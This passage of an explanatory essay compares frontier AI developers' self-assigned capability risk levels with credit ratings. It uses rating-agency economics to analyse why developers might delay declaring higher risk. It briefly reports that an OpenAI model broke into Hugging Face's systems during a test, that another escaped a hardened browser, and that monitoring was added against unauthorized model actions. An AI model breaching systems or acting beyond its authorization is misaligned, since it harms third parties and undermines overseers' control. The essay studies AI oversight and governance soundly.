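# Self-assigned risk levels for frontier AI models and the incentives to delay raising them

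## What a self-assigned risk level is, and how it compares with a credit rating

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, test new models for abilities that could help cause a disaster, such as making a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or speeding up AI research to a pace nobody can supervise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, which sets out in advance how much of such an ability calls for extra protection. That level of ability is called a capability threshold. A model that reaches one moves to a higher risk level, at which the developer has promised, in one form or another, to add safeguards, restrict who can use the model, or slow down.

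The company that trained the model decides which risk level it belongs in. The same company pays for the safeguards and loses time and revenue if the level is high. Credit rating agencies, which grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay, have a reputation for changing their grades late, and critics blame this partly on the borrower usually paying for the grade. A developer grading its own model seems to have at least as much reason to put off bad news. The relevant measure is the declaration lag, which is the time between a model reaching a threshold, or the first evidence that it may have, and the developer saying so.

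### What the levels measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas, each with two thresholds, High and Critical: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical capability creates a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a regulated or new threat from start to finish without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. In self-improvement,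 a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

To assess a model, OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. If its reviewers want more evidence, they can order what the company calls a deep dive, which may include laboratory studies, attacks by human experts or work by outside evaluators. The scores alone don't settle the decision, because OpenAI also allows for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence." It treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users keep finding ways to get more out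 of a model after its release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company rewrote as version 3.0 in February 2026, sets four thresholds. The first two are help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and help with new kinds whose damage could far exceed that of COVID-19. The third, sabotage, depends on a model's circumstances as well as its skill. A model meets it if people rely on it heavily and give it wide access to sensitive systems, so that it could plausibly do lasting damage. A model reaches the fourth, automation of research, when it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

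Anthropic (2026) had amended the policy three times by the end of May. One amendment explains that the research threshold refers to a doubling in the overall progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. The two differ considerably, because a laboratory whose staff work twice as fast may still be limited by the same supply of chips. Anthropic promises to publish its evidence and argue from it in Risk Reports, which version 3.0 schedules every three to six months, but it does not commit in advance to particular tests for any of the four thresholds.

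Anthropic no longer applies its AI Safety Level (ASL) labels to models, though older accounts of its policy refer to "ASL-3 models." In 2023 the labels covered both models and their safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic narrowed them to the safeguards, and since version 3 of the policy it has used them only for protections it already maintains. ASL-3 now refers to a package that includes filters to catch weapons-related requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security controls on the model itself. For more capable future models, Anthropic has dropped the numbered lists of controls, which it found too rigid.

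Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, sets them for misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), for machine-learning research and, more tentatively, for models that might work out how to evade human control. Its testers run early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold, which a model should trigger before it can cross a critical level unnoticed between rounds of tests.

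### Who signs off

At OpenAI, the test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body drawn from different parts of the company. The group can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research, but it only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI notes that leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster." The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above both and can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

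Anthropic's staff draft each Risk Report, and colleagues who did not write it look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in choosing directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway, both bodies must approve the report first.

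Google DeepMind leaves approval to internal governance bodies. So at all three companies, the people responsible for revenue, or people who report to them, decide the risk level. Outsiders may test and comment, and Anthropic commits to an outside review in some circumstances, but none of the frameworks lets an outsider make the final decision.

### What a higher level obliges the company to do

OpenAI's obligations are the most explicit, and they differ by area. A model that is High in biology needs strong safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it, and tighter security while OpenAI develops it. A High level in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehavior when OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. A High level in self-improvement requires only the security controls. Critical is a much bigger step in every area, because OpenAI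 is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The 2025 text contains no such standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but as far as the public record shows, a model reached that level before the update. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. In September it confirmed the level and released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company thought the level required protection against malicious users and against unauthorized actions by the model itself. OpenAI thus assigned the level and also defined its requirements while launching the model.

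The episode gives some idea of how much stricter safeguards can slow research. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and monitoring of every use of the model as an agent, including during training and evaluation. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research." OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, was still on hold.

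Not all of this follows from the risk level. A few weeks earlier, during a test, another OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused training for two weeks after that breach. The new level is the reason OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools and protects the model with the strictest tier of security. The level also had commercial drawbacks. At release OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and it warned ordinary customers that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. Still, OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first announcement, which is a short time for a level that, as written, requires a halt.

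OpenAI has said it will change its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way because models were approaching or reaching levels that the company had only imagined when it wrote most of the document in 2023. No replacement appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI used the 2025 definition when it placed Astra at Critical in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to public release. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's own handling of the most serious risks.

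Anthropic has moved the other way, toward softer consequences. Under earlier versions of its policy, it committed not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now uses two columns for each threshold. The first lists what the company plans to do regardless of others. For known kinds of weapons, it plans to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, its plans include logging and analyzing all critical development work and pursuing ambitious security projects. The second column lists what the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. It reasons that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace.

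Anthropic still firmly promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. It will hold back as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has strong protections that Anthropic does not yet match. In other cases, crossing a threshold mostly commits the company to explaining itself publicly and following the plans in the first column.

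Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it publicly releases a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level. A safety case is a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For models that reach one of the research levels, the company also requires a safety case before large-scale internal use. Its framework also recommends a grade of security for each level.

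The incentive to delay is strongest where reaching a level brings a halt. The developer then loses much more if a model is just over the boundary than just under it, so it has the most to gain from finding that the model falls just short. Anthropic's arrangement requires less of the company when a model reaches a level, so it should tempt the company less to delay, but the public also gets less when the company announces the level.

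### How credit ratings work

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. Agencies rate companies, cities and countries, as well as individual bonds. Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, dominate the business. S&P's scale runs from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D, for a borrower that has defaulted. Plus and minus signs mark finer steps. Moody's scale is much the same, but its grades are written slightly differently (Aaa, Baa and so on).

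The most important line on the ladder separates investment grade (BBB– and above) from speculative grade, or "junk" (BB+ and below). Many insurers and pension funds face rules limiting how much junk they can hold, so a borrower downgraded one step across the line can lose a large group of lenders at once. This is also a cliff, and a borrower near it will care a great deal about when the agency changes its rating.

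Until about 1970, investors paid for credit ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Since then, most agencies have charged the issuer, meaning the borrower that sells the bonds. These agencies can publish their ratings free to everyone, but their income depends on the companies they grade. A few smaller agencies still sell ratings to investors.

Rating agencies can signal a change before they make it. An outlook (positive, stable or negative) shows which way a rating is likely to move over the next six months to two years. A watchlist placement is more urgent, and usually means that the agency is examining a particular event and expects to decide within about three months. OpenAI's August announcement that it could not rule out Critical capability worked rather like a watchlist notice, except that OpenAI tightened its controls at once, while a watchlist notice leaves the rating unchanged.

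Rating migration is the movement of borrowers between grades over time. Agencies publish it as a table, with rows for the grade at the start of the year and columns for the grade at the end. Suppose 1,000 companies start the year at BBB. By the end, 900 are still BBB, 40 have risen, 55 have fallen and 5 have defaulted. Those shares make up the BBB row. Companies whose grade didn't change are on the table's diagonal. If most companies are there, their risk may really have been steady, or the ratings may be sticky, meaning that they stayed the same when the risk changed.

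Credit ratings fall as risk increases, while AI risk levels rise. Raising a model's risk level is therefore the counterpart of downgrading a borrower, and a developer that is slow to raise a level resembles a rating agency that is slow to downgrade.

### Three arrangements side by side

Some ratings in finance are also self-assigned. Under the international bank rules known as Basel, large banks may estimate how likely their own borrowers are to default, if their supervisor permits it. The riskier the bank says its loans are, the more capital it must hold against them, which limits its new lending and its payouts to shareholders.

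| | Agency rating a paying client | Bank rating its own loans | Developer rating its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency's rating committee | The bank, using a method its supervisor has approved | The developer's leadership |
| Who loses by bad news | The borrower, and the agency if the client leaves | The bank, which must hold more capital | The developer, which may have to add safeguards, limit access or wait |
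| What later tests the rating | Defaults | Defaults and loan losses | Incidents and better tests, where there are any |
| Who can change the scale | The agency, for all its clients at once | The bank, with its supervisor's consent | The developer |

A developer that assigns its own risk levels is more like a bank rating its own loans than a credit rating agency. Giving a client a lower rating hurts an agency only indirectly, if the client takes its business elsewhere, and the agency has a reputation among investors to protect. A bank is hurt directly when it marks down its own loans, as a developer is when it raises its own model's risk level. But a bank has a supervisor who approves its rating method and can punish it for overly favorable results, while developers largely lack such a supervisor.

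### Where the comparison breaks down

Credit ratings can be checked against what borrowers later do. With thousands of rated borrowers, anyone can see whether BB companies default more often than A companies, and how long before a default the agency changed its rating. An AI risk level can't be checked this way. If nobody builds a weapon with a model's help, the model may have been incapable of giving that help, the safeguards may have held, or nobody may have tried. Frontier developers also release only a handful of major models a year, far too few for anything like a rating agency's migration table, which shows how often borrowers move from one rating to another.

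Cybersecurity comes closest to having a clear-cut test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data included material from the benchmark, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on that set, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led sessions, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system. This is strong evidence, but the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems," so somebody at OpenAI had to judge whether Astra had exploited enough systems to count as "many."

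Other areas are harder to assess. Testers cannot let a novice finish a biological weapon to see whether the model's help was enough. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold for automating research, as its policy then defined it, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like." The more an assessment depends on judgment, the harder it is for an outsider to tell whether a developer's doubts are honest or just convenient.

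Credit risk and AI risk also tend to change in different ways. A company's finances can get worse and then recover, and rating agencies give this as a reason to downgrade slowly, because a downgrade that they must reverse six months later doesn't help investors. This argument is much weaker for AI developers. Each generation of models tends to be more capable than the last, and even a model that stays the same can turn out to be more capable than its first testers found. A developer may assign a model a higher level as a precaution and later learn that it was below the threshold, but a real capability rarely disappears while the developer waits.

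A risk level also measures something narrower than a credit rating does. An agency rating a bond takes into account its collateral and other protections. OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe what a model without safeguards could do for a determined user, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards make release acceptable. A Critical model with good safeguards could therefore be safer to release than a High model with poor ones.

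Raising a model's risk level can also benefit the company, whereas a credit downgrade does not benefit a borrower. A higher level can signal that the model is more capable, and customers pay for capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed and, in the next sentence, as its first to reach Critical. A developer that wants to appear ahead of its rivals might even raise the level early. It is hard to say how far this benefit offsets the burden of the safeguards, and it probably depends on how much the new level would delay a launch.

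The largest difference from a credit rating may be that the developer controls the scale. Agencies revise their methods too, but a revision applies to every borrower they rate, and investors can compare the result with other agencies' grades and with bond prices. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the framework and leadership decides, as with decisions about models. The 2025 revision removed the levels "low" and "medium," which OpenAI said had played no part in its work. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The May 2026 amendment revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Such revisions can be sensible, since the first definitions were guesses about models that did not yet exist. But if a developer raises a threshold before a model reaches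 it, the model keeps its old level and no late upgrade appears in the record.

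## Why a rater might delay bad news: the theory

Most economic models of credit rating agencies explain why an agency would give too high an initial grade. Economists have written less about why it would change a grade too late. But an agency that learns of trouble and keeps the old grade makes much the same choice as one that gives a weak new bond a generous grade. It makes that choice again every month until it acts, each time weighing the benefit of a contented client against the damage if the truth comes out.

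### What an inflated grade earns

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this choice with a single investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Only a bad investment can default. The agency posts its fee, receives a private signal about the investment's quality, and shows the borrower a report. The borrower pays only if it wants the agency to publish the report. No borrower wants a bad report published, so the agency earns its fee only by offering a good one.

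If the investment later defaults, investors find out whether the agency lied, and if it did they ignore its reports from then on. Bolton and colleagues call this assumption "somewhat extreme," since in practice it is hard to prove even afterwards that an agency misled anyone. An agency with a bad signal lies when

F > q × R

where F is the fee, R is the future profit it would lose, and q is the chance that a default exposes the lie. Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time and bad investments default a quarter of the time. Then q is 20%, and the agency will lie for any fee worth more than a fifth of its future profits.

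Some investors are "trusting" and take grades at face value, while others are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives. Bolton and colleagues suggest pension fund managers as an example of trusting investors, since their pay may depend very little on how the investments turn out. Trusting investors will pay more for a well-rated bond, so the agency can charge more for a good grade when there are more of them. Inflated grades are therefore most likely in a boom, when trust is high and there are few defaults to expose the agency. They are also more likely for a large or regular client. Better information has a mixed effect because it makes a good grade more valuable to trusting investors but also raises the chance of exposure.

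With two agencies, the borrower can ask both for a report and publish only the better one, a practice called ratings shopping. Bolton and colleagues find that shopping can leave the market working less well than it would with a single agency, even though two honest grades would tell investors more than one would.

A developer that rates its own model charges no fee, but it gains from a favorable level by not having to build more safeguards or postpone a launch. Because it is its own only client, it is the extreme case of an agency that depends on one large client. Customers, officials and members of the public who cannot test a frontier model themselves are in the same position as the trusting investors, since they have to take the company's word.

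A developer can't shop between agencies, because nobody else assigns a level that binds it. But it can do something similar by running many tests and giving the most weight to the reassuring ones, particularly if its framework leaves the final decision to an overall judgment. The finding about competition doesn't transfer, because AI companies compete to sell models, not to grade them. However, a close rival makes each week of delay in releasing a model more expensive.

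The assumption about exposure transfers worst, because a dangerous capability, unlike a default, may never come to light. In *Believe Only What You See*, Elamin models a rating agency that stays in business indefinitely. If investors can never verify its ratings, no equilibrium exists in which the agency reveals what it knows, because it has no lasting reason to do so. If there is any chance of verification, however small, the agency can be fully honest, provided it cares enough about the future. Elamin uses this result to explain why agencies did better at rating ordinary bonds than structured finance, in which banks bundle loans and sell slices with different degrees of risk.

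On this reasoning, a developer's risk levels for cybersecurity should be more reliable than its levels for biology, because outsiders can more easily expose a mistake in cybersecurity. The patience condition is also doubtful for a company that expects the next two or three years to determine its future.

### Whether reputation is enough

Rating agencies usually reply that their reputation is worth far more to them than any one client's fee. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, test this claim in a model of a single agency whose reputation depends on its record. In the model, reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. Bolton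 and colleagues describe the possible result as a cycle in which the agency builds trust by grading accurately and then uses that trust to sell inflated grades. As evidence, Mathis and colleagues show that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over the eight years before they wrote.

If the theory is right, a developer's record of raising risk levels promptly is weak evidence that it will do so next time. It may promptly raise the levels of several models when the consequences for its business are minor, earn a reputation for candor, and still be late when the consequences are serious.

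It is less clear whether reputation would restrain an AI developer. Nearly all its income comes from models that it grades itself, which looks like the case in which reputation fails. But reputation would be a strong restraint if a scandal over one model could drive customers away from all the developer's products. The answer depends largely on whether customers care if the risk level is accurate. Investors buy ratings at least partly for their accuracy, while most customers of an AI company want a capable model and have little use for its risk level.

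In *Credit Rating Industry*, Jeon and Lovo (2013) describe a similar dispute about credit rating agencies. One view is that agencies depend on their reputation, which keeps them honest only if it is worth more than what they would gain from a false rating. The other is that regulations favoring highly rated bonds make a good rating valuable even if nobody believes it. The major agencies stayed powerful after the 2008 financial crisis ruined their reputations, which supports the second view, though Jeon and Lovo see some truth in both.

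Concern for its reputation can also make a rater's ratings less accurate, even when it has no conflict of interest. Mariano (2008) models an agency that has both public and private information about a project and wants to limit damage to its reputation. The agency may ignore its private information and sometimes even contradict the public information. It can give too many bad ratings if it has no competitors, and too many good ones if it has a competitor.

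### When the rating changes the risk

An honest agency may also hesitate to downgrade a borrower because the downgrade itself can cause a default. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models a company whose interest payments rise when its rating falls, and whose owners choose when to default. A low rating leads the owners to default sooner because the debt is more expensive, so the rating turns out to be correct. A high rating also turns out to be correct, because lower interest payments help the company survive longer.

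Manso deliberately leaves out conflicts of interest. The agency in his model wants only to be accurate, but several policies may be accurate. He calls the extremes the soft and the tough equilibrium. In one numerical example, bankruptcy costs are about 10% of the company's assets under the tough equilibrium and almost nothing under the soft one. A small fee that the borrower pays for as long as it survives would encourage the agency to choose the soft policy. Payment by the rated company therefore does some good, provided the fee is small compared with the agency's reputation.

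The soft equilibrium can be so fragile that a small shock removes it. Tougher ratings and earlier default then reinforce each other until the company drops several grades or fails. A rating that holds for years and then collapses therefore doesn't prove bias. Jeon and Lovo report that Moody's left Greece's rating unchanged from 2003 until December 2009, then cut it by nine steps in fifteen months. The feedback in Manso's model could produce a similar pattern, though critics see a long delay followed by a rush to catch up.

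Agencies have struggled with this circularity. Some loan contracts contain rating triggers, which impose penalties on a borrower if its rating falls. Enron, an energy company, had several. In December 2001, just after Enron collapsed, S&P explained why it usually left such triggers out of its ratings. Manso quotes its reasoning: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense." By October 2004, S&P had come to accept that a rating could reflect these triggers from the start.

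A credit downgrade can make default more likely, which is an argument for rating a fragile borrower leniently. That argument gives an AI developer no reason to rate its own model leniently, because raising the model's risk level mostly has the opposite effect, bringing safeguards that make harm less likely.

Anthropic's argument against stopping alone could give a developer a non-commercial reason to delay raising its risk level. If the argument is right, a level that forces a pause might increase the overall danger. An outsider can't easily distinguish this motive from a commercial one, since both would lead the developer to delay.

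Feedback can also be more benign, because the prospect of a higher level can lead a company to reduce the danger before announcing that level. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on how much access people give a model, so a company that cuts back access may bring the model below the threshold again.

### Caution without a conflict

A rater with nothing to gain from delay may still wait because it dislikes reversing its rating changes. Moody's says that investors want stable ratings, and that it changes a rating only if it is unlikely to reverse the change soon afterwards. Löffler (2002), in *Avoiding the rating bounce*, works out how much delay this policy alone would cause.

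Löffler represents a borrower's credit quality as a number that moves up or down at random each month. One unit is a typical change over a year (one standard deviation), and the scale has 17 grades, each about 0.91 units wide. Borrowers usually cross a grade boundary by a small amount. A borrower that has only just reached a boundary has a 50% chance of being back on the old side a year later, and only an 18% chance of being past the next boundary. An agency that changed its rating at every crossing would therefore keep reversing itself.

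To avoid this, the agency waits until the borrower is past the boundary by a clear margin:

margin = z × √m

Here m is the period, in years, over which the agency wants to avoid a reversal, and z is the number of standard deviations that keeps the chance of a reversal acceptably low. If the agency accepts a 20% chance of reversal within a year, z is 0.84 and the margin is also 0.84, nearly the width of a whole grade.

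Löffler then simulated 10,000 ten-year histories for each version of the policy. About 35% of borrowers keep the same grade for a year without any margin, compared with 55% if the agency accepts a 20% chance of reversal within six months and 87% under the strictest version. Because a margin delays downgrades, borrowers reach a higher default risk before the agency acts. A typical BB borrower starts with a 0.94% chance of default within a year. In the month before a downgrade, the median chance is 1.04% without a margin, 1.30% under the six-month policy and 2.41% under the strictest one. The figure is 1.16% for an agency that reviews its ratings only twice a year but then acts at once, so avoiding reversals can delay downgrades more than reviewing ratings only every six months.

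So an agency can be very late without favoring anyone. Unlike occasional reviews alone, the policy also produces runs of rating changes in the same direction, about as often as researchers have found them in real ratings.

The argument for delay is weaker for AI because AI capabilities rarely recede, and Löffler's arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much weaker. If credit quality moved steadily toward and past the boundary by one grade's width a year, a borrower that had only just crossed it would have an 18% chance of being back a year later. An agency that accepted a 20% chance of reversal would therefore need no margin. Another honest reason for a developer to wait is that its first tests may be wrong, but it can deal with that by testing again quickly, whereas a credit agency has to wait to see what happens to the borrower.

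Rating agencies' dislike of reversals is also partly self-interested. Löffler (2011), in *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?*, finds that Moody's share price falls noticeably when the agency reverses a rating, but does not react consistently when a highly rated borrower defaults. Shareholders thus reward an agency more reliably for avoiding reversals than for avoiding mistakes. A developer might face a similar reaction if it announced a higher risk level with great publicity and had to withdraw it a month later.

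A rater can also delay bad news without lying, because it hasn't looked hard enough to find it. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) models an agency that has to work to learn about a project, when nobody can observe how hard it works. The strongest incentive for a careful first rating is to pay the agency only if it gives the same rating twice and the project's results bear it out. But then an agency that got the first rating wrong earns nothing from the second and has no reason to work on it. The best compromise pays the agency something after a mistake, but too little to make it work hard on the second rating, so it is slow to admit the error.

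Reassessing a risk level also costs money. *Why They Keep Missing*, a study of credit ratings for countries, separates an agency's decision to reassess a country from its decision about the grade. Agencies choose when to reassess partly for reasons unrelated to the country's economic condition. A developer that has cleared a model for release can similarly choose when to reassess it. Another round of tests takes staff and computing power away from the next model, and the results can only leave the released model's risk level unchanged or raise it.

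### A worked example

A simple rule shows how much the cost of a level can matter. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real company. Suppose that a developer upgrades its model once

p × L ≥ C

where p is the developer's own estimate of the probability that the model is above the threshold, L is what the developer itself would lose if the model is above and wrongly stays below, and C is the cost of upgrading. L covers things like lawsuits and lost customers, and it already allows for the chance that nobody ever finds out.

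Let L be $500 million. If upgrading costs $50 million in extra safeguards, the developer upgrades when p reaches 10%, because 10% of $500 million is $50 million. If the higher level forces a pause that costs $400 million, it waits until p reaches 80%. Suppose p starts at 5% and rises by five points a month as test results come in. The developer then upgrades in month 1 if the cost is $50 million and in month 15 if it is $400 million. The model and the evidence are the same in both cases, and the developer reads the evidence honestly, so the fourteen-month difference comes entirely from the cost of the higher level. If the pause cost more than $500 million, the developer would never upgrade, even if it were certain that the model was over the line.

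Including harm to everyone in L makes an upgrade worthwhile at a much lower probability. Suppose a model wrongly left below the threshold has a 5% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $200 billion. That adds $10 billion to L, and even the expensive upgrade becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 4%, which is below the starting point. Weak verification raises the required probability. If outsiders were only half as likely to discover the mistake, the developer's own L would fall to $250 million.

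| Loss the developer counts | Cost of upgrading | Acts when p reaches | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, $500 million | $50 million | 10% | 1 |
| Its own, $500 million | $400 million | 80% | 15 |
| Its own with half the chance of exposure, $250 million | $50 million | 20% | 3 |
| Its own with half the chance of exposure, $250 million | $400 million | never | never |
| Everyone's, $10.5 billion | $50 million | 0.5% | 0 |
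| Everyone's, $10.5 billion | $400 million | 4% | 0 |

A calculation that is fair to everyone would also count what users lose while they wait. If the pause cost them another $1 billion in benefits, its total cost would be $1.4 billion, and the right time to upgrade would be month 2. That is later than month 0 but still more than a year before the developer would upgrade if it considered only its own interests.

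The same rule can account for ordinary caution. Suppose the developer also assigns a $50 million cost to the embarrassment of upgrading a model that turns out to be below the threshold. With the cheap upgrade, it would wait until p reached about 18% and act in month 3 instead of month 1. In this example, the embarrassment adds two months of delay and the cost of a pause adds fourteen, though other numbers would give other proportions.

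The rule treats the decision as all or nothing, but a developer that waits a month risks only a month's worth of harm and may learn that the model is safe after all. That is a good reason to wait briefly when a decisive test is about to finish. The rule also treats the growth of p as outside the developer's control, although the developer decides how much testing to do. If lighter testing made p rise by only 2.5 points a month, the expensive upgrade would come in month 30. Measuring the declaration lag from the first strong evidence would miss much of this delay, because the evidence itself would arrive late.

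### Four tests

An outsider cannot observe p or L, and a developer that waits for commercial reasons can truthfully say that the evidence was uncertain. But the theory suggests four patterns that would help distinguish delay caused by a conflict of interest from ordinary caution.

A rater that loses by reporting bad news should report it more slowly than good news. In Löffler's simulations, the agency requires the same margin before raising or lowering a rating, so dislike of reversals alone delays both upgrades and rating downgrades. A longer delay for downgrades would suggest a conflict of interest, but not prove one. Löffler notes that downgrades have more serious consequences for borrowers than upgrades do, because investment rules can force investors to sell and loan terms can restrict what the borrower does. An agency that cares about its clients would therefore be especially careful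 to avoid a downgrade it might have to reverse. Critics would answer that such an agency cares too much about its clients.

This comparison should be more revealing for AI, because a disinterested rater of dangerous capabilities ought to report bad news faster than good news. Missing a danger could lead to deaths, while a false alarm wastes some time and money. However, developers rarely have reason to lower a model's level, so the comparison may have to rely on how quickly they publish other good news, such as results that clear a model.

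A second sign of conflict is a lag that grows with the harm a change would do, as in the worked example. Löffler's agency waits for the same margin at every boundary, but an agency that fears for its income should wait longest where a change would hurt the client most. Manso cites Kraft's finding that agencies are reluctant to downgrade borrowers whose debt contracts contain rating triggers. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) examines whether agencies' conflicts of interest also affect debt whose cost depends on the borrower's performance, a simpler and older market than that for the mortgage securities of the financial crisis.

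An agency can defend this pattern by pointing out that a downgrade may push the borrower into default. A developer mostly cannot use that defense, because raising a model's risk level makes the model safer. But a developer can fairly say that the levels with the most demanding requirements also describe the most extreme capabilities, which are the hardest to establish. A good comparison therefore needs levels that are about equally hard to assess but differ in how much they require of the developer. OpenAI's High level nearly allows this comparison, because it requires less of the company for self-improvement than for biology.

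A more direct test is to compare raters. If a conflict of interest causes the delay, raters with nothing to lose should change their ratings sooner on the same evidence. Raters often see different evidence, though, because a company usually shows more to a rater it has hired than to an outsider. The faster rater should also not be wrong much more often, or it may just be too quick to raise alarms. Even a clear difference in speed may have a cause other than reluctance to announce bad news. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh find that ratings contain larger errors when the company orders them than when investors do, because the agency puts in less effort. Less effort will also tend to make an agency notice trouble later.

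The last pattern is bunching in the test results. If a score of 50 moves a model to a higher level and the developer wants to avoid that, an unusual number of results should fall just below 50, with a gap just above. Caution alone wouldn't cause this, because a cautious rater may hesitate over a score of 52 but has no reason to turn it into a 49. Bunching is therefore good evidence that someone has adjusted the results or kept testing until a convenient one came up.

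Showing bunching requires a numerical boundary and many results, and frontier developers provide few of either. Bunching is easier to look for when companies set their test cutoffs in advance. But its absence would not rule out delay by a developer like the one in the worked example, which reports all its scores honestly but is slow to act on them.

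## How slowly credit ratings change

Credit ratings have decades of dated records, so they are useful for testing whether raters report bad news late. Most of the records come from the agencies themselves. Staff of the SEC, the American securities regulator, said in January 2025 that registered agencies must file statistics on their ratings' performance every year and publish them free of charge. The law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings, so it does not assess their quality.

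### Reading a migration table

S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) covers the companies that S&P has rated since 1981. The table shows the 1981–2024 averages for where companies in five of S&P's rating categories stood a year later.

| Rating at start of year | Same category | Higher | Lower | In default | No longer rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
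| A | 89.4% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 0.05% | 4.0% |
| BBB | 87.3% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 0.14% | 5.7% |
| BB | 78.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% | 0.56% | 9.2% |
| B | 75.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 12.4% |
| CCC to C | 45.1% | 13.8% | – | 26.1% | 15.0% |

The last column covers companies that dropped out of the ratings, for instance after a merger. Without them, the share of BBB companies that stayed BBB rises to about 93%. The categories also hide small moves. A company that falls two notches (the agencies' smallest steps), from BBB+ to BBB–, still counts as BBB.

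The shares of ratings raised and lowered in a single year can differ greatly from the average. In 2024, S&P raised 9.6% of its ratings and lowered 5.8%. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, it raised 2.7% and lowered 18.5%. Conditions kept improving in 2025, when defaults fell by 19%, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*. KBRA, a smaller agency, made about 2.5 upgrades for every downgrade between 2011 and 2025, whereas S&P has lowered more ratings than it has raised since 1981. These ratios depend so much on the period and the mix of borrowers that they are poor evidence of leniency.

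The default column is also an average. About 2.9% of B companies default in a typical year, but 13.8% did in 1991 and 0.25% did in 2007. S&P presents its ratings as a ranking of companies by default risk, so it need not lower every B company's rating when a recession makes all of them riskier. An investor who wants to know the chance of default this year may think a rating change is overdue when S&P thinks the ranking is still right.

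### Comparing ratings with faster measures

A migration table can't show whether a rating stayed the same because the company's risk did. Researchers need a second measure of that risk to find out.

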